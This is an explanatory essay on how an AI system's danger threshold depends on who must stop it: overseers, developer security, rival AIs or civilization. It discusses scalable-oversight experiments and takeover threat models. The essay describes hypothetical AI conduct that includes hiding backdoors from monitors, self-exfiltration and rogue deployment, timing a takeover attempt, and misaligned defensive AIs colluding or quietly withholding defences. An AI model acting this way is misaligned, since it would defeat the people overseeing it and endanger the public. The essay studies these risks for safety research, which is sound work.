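# Dangerous compared with what? Overseers, developer security, rival AIs and civilization as measures of AI danger

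## What a danger threshold is and why it needs a comparison

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often ask at what point a system becomes dangerous. The answer depends partly on the system and partly on whoever would have to stop it, which could be the engineer who checks its work, the security team that guards the company's computers, other AI systems, or civilization as a whole. People who disagree about how near the danger is have often compared AI systems with different opponents, sometimes without saying so.

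Suppose a company has an AI system that writes software, and a second AI program, the monitor, checks the code for sabotage. The system can hide a flaw that the monitor will miss. It cannot steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because the company's security is too good. It is slightly more capable than the best systems at two competing companies. It is far weaker than the world's combined defenders, meaning security firms, laboratories, police forces, armies and the AI they use. Is this system dangerous?

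The system is dangerous compared with the monitor, because it would succeed if it tried to plant a back door in the company's code. It is not dangerous compared with the company's security, because an attempt to escape would fail. Whether it is dangerous compared with the two rivals is unclear. A slight lead might let it reach an unpatched server first, but would not let it hold off two systems that are nearly as good. It would lose against the whole world, though it might do a good deal of damage first. These verdicts are consistent because each concerns a different harm and a different opponent.

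### The basic terms

A danger threshold is the level of capability at which an AI system would succeed if it tried to cause a stated harm. Success depends on who or what would try to stop the system, so every threshold needs a comparison class, which is the set of people, systems or institutions whose ability to stop an AI determines the threshold. Changing the harm or the comparison class can change whether the same system is above the threshold.

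The words "if it tried" matter too, because an AI system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) distinguishes misalignment from ordinary malfunction, describing misaligned behavior as unintended but competent. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock has made a mistake, while a misaligned one is more like an employee who steals from the firm. Carlsmith adds that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, let alone with more intelligence than the people containing it. A misaligned system might be, so measuring its danger requires comparing its abilities with those of whatever opposes it.

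Such a system does harm only if it has sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, discusses these three conditions in relation to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

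*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides access more finely, into affordances and permissions. An affordance is a resource or opening that lets a system affect the world, such as an email account. A permission is an authorization to use an affordance. For example, a system will not post to a social media site if it can read the posts there but has no permission to publish, or if it has permission to publish but no connection to the site.

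A danger threshold combines what a system can do with what its operators let it do, and assumes the system is inclined to cause harm. This assumption is practical because, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), research on propensities remains sparse, while there is more evidence on capabilities. The assumption also means that the threshold doesn't measure how likely harm is, so a system well past it may be well behaved.

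Ability and permission cannot be scored separately and added up, because a capable system may be able to gain access that its operators withheld. It might break into an account or persuade someone to open one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* similarly cautions that whether safety measures are sufficient depends on the capability of the system they constrain. There is also no agreed level at which concern should begin. Stix and colleagues found that researchers disagree about which capabilities matter and what they consist of, and that there is no settled way to count several moderate abilities acting together.

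The most demanding threshold in common use is the decisive strategic advantage, the ability to disempower all of humanity if one tries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014 by reference to complete world domination. The threshold is relative. EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The entry also points out that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. An AI that wrecked civilization and was itself wrecked in the process would not have dominated the world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. So a system that lacks a decisive strategic advantage can still be very dangerous.

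### Yudkowsky's examples

The first critical try is the first time anyone runs a system that could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe if it were misaligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, made the idea prominent. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) gave 43 reasons for thinking so, which he calls lethalities. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) Lethality 3 is that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, because failure at that level leaves nobody to try again.

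The text published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives five examples of that level. Several involve a "nanosystem", machinery built at the scale of molecules.

| Example | What the system is smart enough to do | How it gets the access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Build a nanosystem | Its operators explicitly authorize the work |
| (b) | Build a nanosystem | It reaches the internet without authorization and pays a human to put the ingredients together |
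| (c) | Build something smarter than itself | It reaches the internet without authorization and uses the machines it can hack |
| (d) | Treat humans as manipulable machinery | Any two-way channel with humans, authorized or not |
| (e) | Improve itself until it can do (b) or (d) | As in (b) or (d) |

The two nanosystem builders have the same engineering skill, but only one has permission to build. The other gets around the lack of permission, so a company that withholds authorization raises the danger threshold without removing it.

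Most of these are fixed thresholds, meaning that they name a task the AI can perform and assume the world's defenses won't change. Whether an AI can build a nanosystem depends on its engineering skill, but whether it can use that skill to kill everybody also depends on those defenses. In Yudkowsky's fuller version of the story, the AI emails DNA sequences to firms that send back proteins, then bribes or persuades someone to mix them in a beaker. If those firms screened every order with AI as good at biology as the system placing it, the plan might well fail at the first email, even though the system would be as skilled as before. The fixed threshold therefore assumes that firms fill such orders without screening them.

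The opponents are easier to see in the hacking and manipulation examples. How many machines a system can hack depends on who secured them, and how easily it can steer people depends on the people and the advice they have. Yudkowsky's wording leaves no room for either the security or the people to improve. That may be fair for human psychology, at least over a few years, but it is a much stranger assumption for computer security, where defenders can use the same advances as attackers.

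A relative threshold, by contrast, moves as the comparison class gets stronger or weaker. Yudkowsky also gives one of these, in a parenthetical note to lethality 10. That lethality says developers cannot teach a system to be safe by letting it do lethal things and penalizing it afterwards, so they must train it at a weaker level where it poses no threat and hope that the lesson carries over. The note limits how strong such a system can be, because "anything substantially smarter than you poses a threat given any realistic level of capability." He thinks an AI that is generally much smarter than humans would probably pose a threat even if all it could do was produce outputs that humans look at.

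That sentence describes a gap between the AI and "you" without mentioning a task, so the threshold depends heavily on who "you" are. It is low for one tired reviewer reading the outputs and higher for a company whose reviewers have capable and trustworthy AI assistants. If those assistants improve as fast as the system under review, the gap may never open. Yudkowsky does not expect AI assistants to prevent the danger, but defending that view requires arguing that they will be untrustworthy or too weak. That is a claim about what the system is being compared with, and it does not follow from how clever the system is.

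The two kinds of threshold also give different forecasts for developers who are not in the lead. According to Lethality 4, two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. That follows from the spread of hardware and know-how if the threshold is fixed. But if it is relative, the five latecomers face defenders who have had two more years of better AI, and some may never cross it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has similarly objected that other AI systems will have transformed research before any system can overpower humanity with nanotechnology.

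Some thresholds look relative but are fixed, because they compare the AI with people at a particular date. Carlsmith counts a system as having "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at tasks, such as science, strategy and persuasion, that confer significant power "in today's world", which was the world of 2021. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, makes the date explicit in *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* (2025) and the discussion below it. He pictures AI reaching the level of a top cybersecurity expert of 2025, then a top hacking team of 2025, then the strongest state of 2025. He agrees that AI will eventually far surpass all of our 2025 capabilities, but says it is a different question whether that would be enough to take over the world as it exists by then.

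### What people can learn from before the threshold

People can run a system below the danger threshold, watch it go wrong and fix the next one, but a bad enough failure above the threshold leaves no chance to try again. The location of the threshold therefore determines how many systems people can safely fail with, and how closely those systems resemble the ones above it. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems provide many kinds of information, but he thinks some problems may appear only at the dangerous level. For example, an AI has no reason to consider killing its programmers and replacing them until it expects that it could.

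Yudkowsky and Nate Soares built their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, around this gap between "before" and "after". Their online supplement compares it to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a safe dictator by first making him mock dictator of his town. Because the townspeople can still beat Bob up, his good behavior there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

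Barak's post responds to that book, whose picture he thinks is too binary. He expects many Bobs, each a bit more capable than the last and given a bit more to run. If they had bad inclinations, he argues, their failures would appear and grow long before one killed everybody, and society would be getting stronger over the same period with AI of its own. He still accepts that a threshold exists, and that the damage could reach the level of extinction if AI systems were deeply integrated into infrastructure and all suddenly turned malicious together. But he thinks humanity will have many chances to prevent this, though it could miss them all.

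But steady growth in ability does not guarantee steady growth in visible trouble. One commenter on Barak's post offered a toy model in which a system's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the system acts only when it estimates that chance at 23%. For 22 days its developer sees nothing wrong. If the developer could fool the system into overestimating its chances by five points, the system would act on day 18, at a true chance of 18%, and the developer would probably survive to study the attempt. The numbers are invented, but the model illustrates that "would succeed" is a matter of probability, and that an AI's own estimate of its odds may determine when anyone finds out. Barak replied that the model treats AI as a single entity, and that with many copies and several companies, some of the attempts would be discovered.

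Another commenter pointed out that there are two thresholds. X is the capability at which a scheming AI, one that hides its real aims, can reliably avoid detection, and Y is the capability at which AIs could collectively take over. X compares AI with its overseers, while Y compares it with civilization as a whole. If Y is far above X, people can study only the schemers below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. Stronger defenses raise Y and give people more time. But unless X rises too, nobody can detect scheming in the AIs of that added period, so people learn much less from it than Barak hopes.

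### Four comparison classes

The smallest comparison class is a system's overseers, the people and AI monitors who directly check its work and can correct or stop it. They guard against harm done through the work itself, such as hidden flaws in code or falsified research results.

The developer's security surrounds the overseers and protects the AI's weights and the computers that run it. It guards against self-exfiltration, in which an AI copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control, and against rogue deployment, in which a set of AI agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment can happen inside the developer's own data center, so keeping the weights from leaving is not enough to prevent one.

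Rival AI systems are other AIs of roughly comparable strength, whoever runs them. They guard against one system becoming so much more powerful than the others that nothing can check it, but they offer no protection if they join forces with it.

The widest comparison is with civilization's AI-assisted capacity, which is everything people and institutions can do to prevent, detect, resist and recover from harm, including with AI systems that work for them. Its purpose is to guard against irrecoverable catastrophe, up to the disempowerment of humanity. In a given attack, the usable capacity is only the part that is in place, trustworthy and fast enough to matter.

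## How changing the comparison moves the threshold

In a simple model that covers all four comparison classes, the gap is the AI's capability minus the comparison class's capacity to stop it. An attempt to cause the stated harm fails while the gap is negative, and the AI crosses its danger threshold when the gap reaches zero.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write this as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where t is time. C_AI stands for the AI capabilities that have serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. C_control is narrower than civilization's AI-assisted capacity because they treat recovery after a catastrophe separately. They warn that they have not calibrated a common scale for the two quantities, so G helps organize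 a comparison but has no measured value.

Both sides of the comparison improve over time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a monograph, includes a model of cyber offense and defense in which the attacker's capability is at first fixed. The monograph then describes this version as a snapshot of a race and lets both sides' capabilities grow.

### A worked example

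The numbers here are invented. The AI starts at 100 points and gains 10 each quarter, so its capability after t quarters is 100 + 10t. Rival AIs follow the same path two quarters behind, which puts them 20 points lower, but acting together adds 30 points to their total. Civilization appears three times, with the same starting level but a different growth rate each time.

| Comparison class | Capacity to stop the AI | When the AI passes it | AI's capability at that point |
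|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers | 110 + 4t | t ≈ 1.7 | 117 |
| Developer security | 120 + 5t | t = 4 | 140 |
| Rival AIs acting together | 110 + 10t | never | – |
| Civilization, no growth | 200 | t = 10 | 200 |
| Civilization, growing by 7 | 200 + 7t | t ≈ 33 | 433 |
| Civilization, growing by 10 | 200 + 10t | never | – |

The same AI, improving at the same rate, becomes dangerous after five months, a year, eight years or never, depending on which defender it is compared with. The time this takes is the defender's initial lead divided by how much faster the AI improves than the defender. Overseers, for example, start 10 points ahead and lose 6 points of that lead each quarter, so the AI overtakes them after five months.

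Relative growth matters more here than starting levels. Adding 7 points of growth a quarter to civilization's defenses delays the crossing from quarter 10 to quarter 33. Without any growth, civilization would need to start at 433 points, more than twice as high, to get the same delay. A large initial lead only delays the crossing if the AI grows faster. The AI never overtakes the rivals, which lead by 10 points, because they grow just as fast.

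An AI can still be dangerous even if it never passes its rivals. The model puts the threshold at zero, but a sensible operator would want some margin for error. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this with a separate boundary, G_crit, beyond which control is inadequate, and they point out that a gap can hold steady at an inadequate level. If a defender needed a 20-point margin to be reliable, for example, the rivals would fail the test in every quarter, although the AI never passes them.

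### Fixed thresholds assume that defense stands still

A fixed threshold is the special case in which defenses don't grow. Someone who estimates the world's defenses once, at 200 points, will predict that AI will match them in quarter 10. That prediction is badly wrong if defenses are growing by 7 or 10 points a quarter.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 that kills almost everyone in 2030 with a dozen biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's capabilities "stay in roughly the same place". The scenario's infographic shows cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and it would be odd if a world with that much medicine could not detect a new virus. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the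 prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. He therefore considers the leading AI's ability to eliminate humanity "a knob whose position is very much up for debate".

A more complex model, from computer security, gives a similar result. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats software flaws as a queue in which they arrive, wait for a patch and leave. Without AI on either side, defenders apply 2.5 patches per unit of time, attackers carry out about 2 exploits, and the expected attack surface (the flaws still open to attack) is about 42%. When only the attackers get AI, exploits rise to about 13 and the attack surface to about 81%. The figures are illustrative, but they show how much of an alarming forecast can come from assuming that only one side speeds up.

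People can also try to move the threshold by improving defenses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) proposes reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread, which raises the second term of the gap and leaves the first unchanged. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes a more ambitious defense that no AI would ever surpass, by maintaining the physical and institutional conditions that keep containment possible however capable an AI becomes.

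Some of the growth in defense could come from AI itself. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but still can't disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Suppose that in the example this help begins when the AI reaches 150 points, in quarter 5, and that civilization's defenses, flat until then, start growing by 7 points a quarter. The AI then passes civilization around quarter 22 instead of quarter 10. Carlsmith is not sure that the sweet spot will exist. AI might become able to disempower humanity before it can do much to help prevent that, or progress might be so fast that AI moves through the sweet spot before anyone has used it.

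### When AI progress speeds up

Suppose that the AI's growth doubles to 20 points a quarter after quarter 4, perhaps because it has started to do much of its developer's research, and that the rivals make the same jump two quarters later. The AI had already reached the level of its overseers and of its developer's security by quarter 4, so those dates stay the same, but the other dates change a good deal.

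| Comparison class | Passed at, with steady growth | Passed at, with doubled growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AIs acting together | never | t = 5 |
| Civilization, no growth | t = 10 | t = 7 |
| Civilization, growing by 7 | t ≈ 33 | t ≈ 10.8 |
| Civilization, growing by 10 | never | t = 14 |

The rivals fail because a two-quarter lag puts them 20 points behind when the AI is gaining 10 points a quarter, but 40 points behind when it is gaining 20. Acting together adds 30 points, which covers the smaller deficit but not the larger one. Kokotajlo (2025), one of the scenario's authors, had a similar worry in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, his reply to Buterin. He thought a six-month lead during very fast progress would probably be too big for aligned AIs to overcome, and would have felt better with several companies within three months of the front. (With a lag of one quarter, the rivals in the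 example are never passed.) The researcher Tom Davidson answered that six months seems manageable, since building physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would both take years.

The result depends heavily on what stays constant when progress speeds up. In the example, the rivals stay two quarters behind. If they instead stayed 20 points behind, because they copied the leader's ideas as quickly as the leader found them, the speed-up would shorten the lead to one quarter and the AI would never pass them.

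The AI passes a civilization growing by 7 at 433 points if the AI's growth is steady, but at only 275 if its growth doubles. The defensive program is the same in both cases, but civilization has less time to build when the AI grows faster. A relative threshold therefore depends on how fast the AI reaches a level as well as on how hard the defenders work. If the defenders also sped up, so that a civilization growing by 10 began growing by 20 two quarters after the AI did, it would stay 80 points ahead indefinitely.

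Straight lines can also understate how much starting levels matter. When two sides grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. Under superexponential growth, where the growth rate itself keeps rising, a small lead can become an enormous one. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this for national economies with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is a constant. If k is 0.1 and two economies start at 2 and 1, then after four periods they stand at 10 and about 1.7, so the leader has gone from twice the other's size to six times its size. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast on global problems, Buterin applied the same reasoning to competing AIs and added that the worst case is a sudden leap that lets whoever finds it first take everything.

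Forethought also found that the outcome depends on which countries are counted together. A country with a quarter of the world's output can outgrow every other country separately if it starts out the largest, but it loses to the remaining three quarters if they trade as a single bloc. Laggards can also catch up by copying, and the leader would need a large, coordinated effort to prevent that.

### There is no common scale

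The example scores an AI, a security team and civilization on the same scale. For the AI, this is only a mild simplification. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' benchmark scores, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the rest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on one scale and finds that a model's position on it predicts its benchmark scores well. It also reports an exception that its sources nicknamed "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

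These scales compare AI models with each other, so the comparison with rival AIs is the easiest to put into numbers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which uses such an index, cautions that it supports only relative comparisons between models, not claims about absolute capability. Researchers can also rate AIs and their overseers from contests between them, much as chess federations rate players. The comparison with civilization is harder because no benchmark scores police forces or vaccine factories.

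According to Sienicki and Sienicki, scoring the AI's capability and the safeguards from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable, because the two indices would still be unrelated. One would have to express the AI's capability as the demands it places on particular safeguards, and then measure how well the safeguards meet those demands.

The choice of scale can even reverse the apparent trend. If an AI goes from 100 to 200 points while its opponent goes from 200 to 350, the opponent's lead grows from 100 points to 150, but the ratio of its score to the AI's falls from 2 to 1.75. Applying the same rescaling to both sides doesn't change when they draw level, but it can change whether the defense seems to be gaining or losing ground in the meantime, which is usually what people are arguing about.

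Being better at a subject also doesn't guarantee a successful defense in it, because defending can be so much harder than attacking that the more capable side still loses. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein predictor that still can't easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker one.

### One weak point can be enough

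Suppose civilization's 200 points are the average of four kinds of defense, which score 230, 230, 210 and 130. If the AI can do the stated harm by getting past any one of them, it succeeds in quarter 3, when it reaches 130, rather than quarter 10. Adding 40 points to each of the three stronger defenses would raise the average to 230 but would not delay the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend separate requirements for different ways of failing, because improvements elsewhere can hide a weak channel in an aggregate score.

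Computer security has this structure. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, while the defender has to look for them all. One defensive task can also hold back another. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models defenders who must both discover and patch flaws while facing a growing number of attackers. In one scenario, patching improves enough but discovery does not, and the attackers overtake the defenders, a problem that averaging the two abilities would have hidden.

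Other defenses reinforce each other. Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which on his figures is enough to stop even measles from spreading, though none of the three would be enough alone.

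Which rule applies depends on the harm. An AI may need to defeat only one weakly defended utility to cause a blackout, but it may need to defeat every independent defense to disempower all of humanity. In that second case, the threshold in the example is the highest number, 230, and the crossing date is quarter 13. Buterin makes a related argument that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking.

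### Total capacity and usable capacity

The gap model gives the right answer only if its second term is civilization's usable capacity rather than its total capacity. A vaccine that nobody has manufactured, for example, counts toward total capacity but not usable capacity, because it protects no one.

An AI that never passes civilization's total capacity can still pass the part that is usable. Suppose that only 60% of capacity is usable in the civilization that grows by 10 a quarter. Its defenses are then 120 + 6t, and the AI passes them in quarter 5. A delay does less damage than losing a fixed fraction, because it lowers the level of the defenses but not their growth. If all of civilization's capacity became usable after a wait of four quarters, its defenses would be 160 + 10t, and the AI would still never pass them.

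Software patches show how the shortfall arises. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observed in 2026 that frontier AI was much better at speeding up the discovery of flaws than the development of patches. Developers must also test each patch for conflicts, and system administrators must test it again before installing it. A flaw that an AI has found but a company has not yet fixed adds only to total capacity.

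*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) separates a society's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability refers to background conditions such as poor infrastructure. Coping capacity is the ability to respond in the immediate aftermath of a shock, and adaptive capacity refers to policies that durably change the risk. If an attack is over in a week, only low vulnerability and coping capacity can help much.

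A similar ambiguity arises when modeling a single company. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith described safety as keeping a developer's "capability frontier" (its most powerful system) inside its "safety range" (the most powerful system it can handle safely). A commenter on the next essay objected that "safety range" could mean either what a company could handle if it did everything right or what it could handle with its actual habits of coordination. The commenter doubted that any company of more than about ten people had ever done everything right in a new field.

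Yudkowsky raised the same doubt about society. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, he asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. This is a fair challenge to anyone who counts a defense as soon as it becomes technically possible, though one missing product does not prove much about what a frightened civilization would do.

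### When the defender is also an AI

The model treats its two terms as independent, but they aren't when both sides use AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI may speed up offense, since attackers can also use tools that find software flaws. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) identifies a second link. It defines R as the insecurity added by one more unit of offensive AI, divided by the insecurity removed by one more unit of defensive AI. Defense has the advantage when R is below 1. But attackers can benefit from degrading the defender's AI tools as well as from stronger attacks, and the more such tools a defender has deployed, the more there is to degrade. R therefore rises as the defender invests more, and the defender can gradually lose an initial advantage.

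Misaligned defenders are a bigger problem. Suppose that in the earlier example, where civilization grows by 10 points a quarter, all of the growth comes from AI systems. If those systems are misaligned and do nothing when the attack comes, civilization is left with its original 200 points, and the attacker passes it in quarter 10. If they join the attacker, civilization loses their strength and the attacker gains it, so the attacker's strength becomes 100 + 20t and it passes civilization in quarter 5.

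This was the main objection to Buterin's optimism. He had said that his countermeasures would work only if the leading AI did not control local security forces, could not hack all the defenses at once, and had not talked the public out of defending itself. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, replied under Kokotajlo's post that in *AI 2027* the defensive technology would come from AI, and that all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If an air filter or a virus detector stood in the way of a takeover, those AIs could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. A third commenter was less sure, because one of the superintelligences might do better by siding with humans against the others.

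Davidson doubted that AIs could hold back defensive inventions without being caught. A company's staff could ask an AI for its 50 most promising ideas for defense, ask human experts for theirs, and grow suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo expected the AI to fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would work, and he did not think the staff would agree on which those were. He conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defenses built, but he was imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI while a few junior employees worried.

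## Compared with the people and systems that oversee it

A company's leaders learn mostly from their AI's overseers whether they are right to trust it. If the AI writes software, the overseers decide whether each piece of code is good enough to use, look for signs that the system has hidden something in it, and feed their verdicts back into training to improve the next version. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines oversight as a combination of understanding and control. It also distinguishes an organization's capacity to oversee from the oversight it achieves, because a company with plenty of skilled reviewers may still skip reviews to save time or money.

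A system exceeds its overseers when it could, if it tried, reliably get bad work past them. This depends on the kind of work. The same system might fool its reviewers about a long program but not about a sudoku, which anyone can check. When overseers approve bad work during training, they also teach the system to produce more of it. In the list published by MIRI, Yudkowsky adds that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns to please them perfectly also learns their errors.

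### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this comparison in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight means using weaker systems to supervise stronger ones. The paper treats oversight as a game between two language models, an overseer called the Guard and a usually more capable model called the Houdini, which tries to get something past the Guard.

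They had many models play both roles against each other, and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Each model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, since a model that is good at hiding things may be bad at finding them. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

When the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and the Guard wins half the time. When the Houdini leads by 400 points, the exponent is 1 and the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The Guard's chance is 24% when it trails by 200 points and 1% when it trails by 800. Because the chance never reaches zero or one, the formula gives a danger threshold only after someone decides how many misses are tolerable. A company that could tolerate one miss in ten would need a Guard rated about 380 points above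 the Houdini.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To say anything about future systems, Engels and colleagues had to connect them to general ability, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assume a relationship in three straight pieces. A model with too little general ability can't play at all, and its game rating sits at a floor, like a toddler's rating at chess. Past some level g₁ the game rating climbs steadily:

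game rating = floor + α × (general rating − g₁)

Past a higher level g₂ the rating stops climbing, because extra intelligence is useless to someone who already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly.

The slope α measures how much a player's skill at the game rises with each point of general ability. Suppose that two players of equal general ability would be evenly matched. If α is 0.5 for both, a Guard who is 400 points behind in general ability is 200 points behind in the game and wins 24% of the time. If α is 2 for both, the same Guard is 800 points behind in the game and wins 1% of the time.

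Engels and colleagues first tried this on a toy game in which players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it. Their ratings started low and flat, rose with the models' general capability, and then levelled off, though some of the weaker models didn't fit this pattern.

### Four oversight games

They then ran four games that look more like oversight.

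In the party game Mafia, one player is secretly the Mafia and the rest are villagers, who are the Guards. The Mafia eliminates someone each night, and during the day the players discuss who it might be and vote someone out. Both sides played better as their general ability rose, and the villagers improved faster.

In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a judge, the Guard, picks the winner without access to the source article. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions and hardly any better on the fourth. More capable debaters did no better, which is unsurprising because every debater faces an opponent.

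Backdoor Code is closest to the example that opened the first section. The Houdini alters a competition-level Python program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output on one input the Houdini chooses. The Guard reads the code without its comments and judges whether it looks malicious. General ability helped the Houdinis a great deal but helped the Guards very little.

Wargames is a role-play about a fictional company, OpenMind. The company's AI tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped. Models with greater general ability were better monitors, but they were only about as good at escaping as less capable models.

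### Overseeing a stronger system in stages

Researchers hope to supervise vastly stronger models in stages, since nobody expects a weak model to do it directly. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

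Adding stages makes each gap smaller but adds more chances to fail. The formula gives these results for a general gap of 400 points when both slopes are 1.

| Stages | Guard and Houdini evenly matched at equal general ability | Guard 400 points ahead at equal general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Adding stages of oversight can greatly improve the chance of success, but only if the game already favors the Guard, which plays the overseer. In an evenly matched game, extra stages only lower that chance. When the game favors the Guard, a second stage helps a little and a third begins to hurt, but the benefit can be much larger when the gap in general ability is wider. If that gap is 1,000 points and the Guard has an 800-point advantage at equal ability, six stages raise the chance of success from 24% to 86%.

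To see whether the overseer has the advantage in real games, Engels and colleagues estimated how often nested oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points. They extended the lines they had fitted to each game and chose the best number of stages.

| Game | Who benefits from more general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
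| Backdoor Code | Mostly the attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The monitor | 9.4% |

The Debate score of 51.7% is worse than it looks. A judge who guesses at random will be right half the time, so the score is barely better than chance, whereas a Guard who plays the other games at random almost never wins.

The other differences depend on how much each side gains from general ability and on which side starts ahead. Wargames has the lowest score even though only its monitors improve, so they must start far behind. If the escaping AI's rating did not change at all with general ability, a success rate of 9.4% would mean that the first monitor starts at least 390 points behind in game skill.

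In Backdoor Code the problem is the attacker's steep slope, but the estimate may be too gloomy. More capable Houdinis were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those from weaker models. Improvement in writing working backdoors has to stop once every backdoor works, yet the estimate assumes that it never stops. Even the strongest Houdinis didn't win much more than half of their games against the weakest Guards. On the other hand, these were simple backdoors that a human would often have spotted, and real attacks can be spread across several files.

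All four percentages are extrapolations from models that scored between 1,103 and 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of only 274 points. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. Engels and colleagues list further limitations. They measured single stages and multiplied the results as if the stages were independent, but a mistake by one overseer could make a mistake by the next more likely. They prompted models to deceive, and these may not behave like a model that has learned to deceive. Their debaters always opposed each other, but advanced debaters might work together to fool the judge. The simulated escapes were also very different from real ones. For example, the narrator put the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, in 12% of the stories.

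The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any actual company. The experiment better supports the more modest conclusion that a system's lead in general ability does not determine whether its overseers can cope. The task matters at least as much, and developers have some choice over the tasks they set.

### Experiments with newer models

Later experiments use newer models but different set-ups, so they cannot confirm or correct those four numbers. They do help explain when a weak judge can oversee a stronger system.

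Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's answer to a coding or logic problem was right. In some runs the judge also received a response from a critic, a second copy of the stronger model that stated whether it agreed with the answer. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as its judge, and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarizing them. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, judges did less checking after receiving its response.

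A judge with a good critic can do better than its own ability would predict, which complicates the picture of a Guard facing a Houdini. It is encouraging that the most capable pairs were the ones that benefited, but the sample was only five pairs, and the critics were not trying to deceive anyone.

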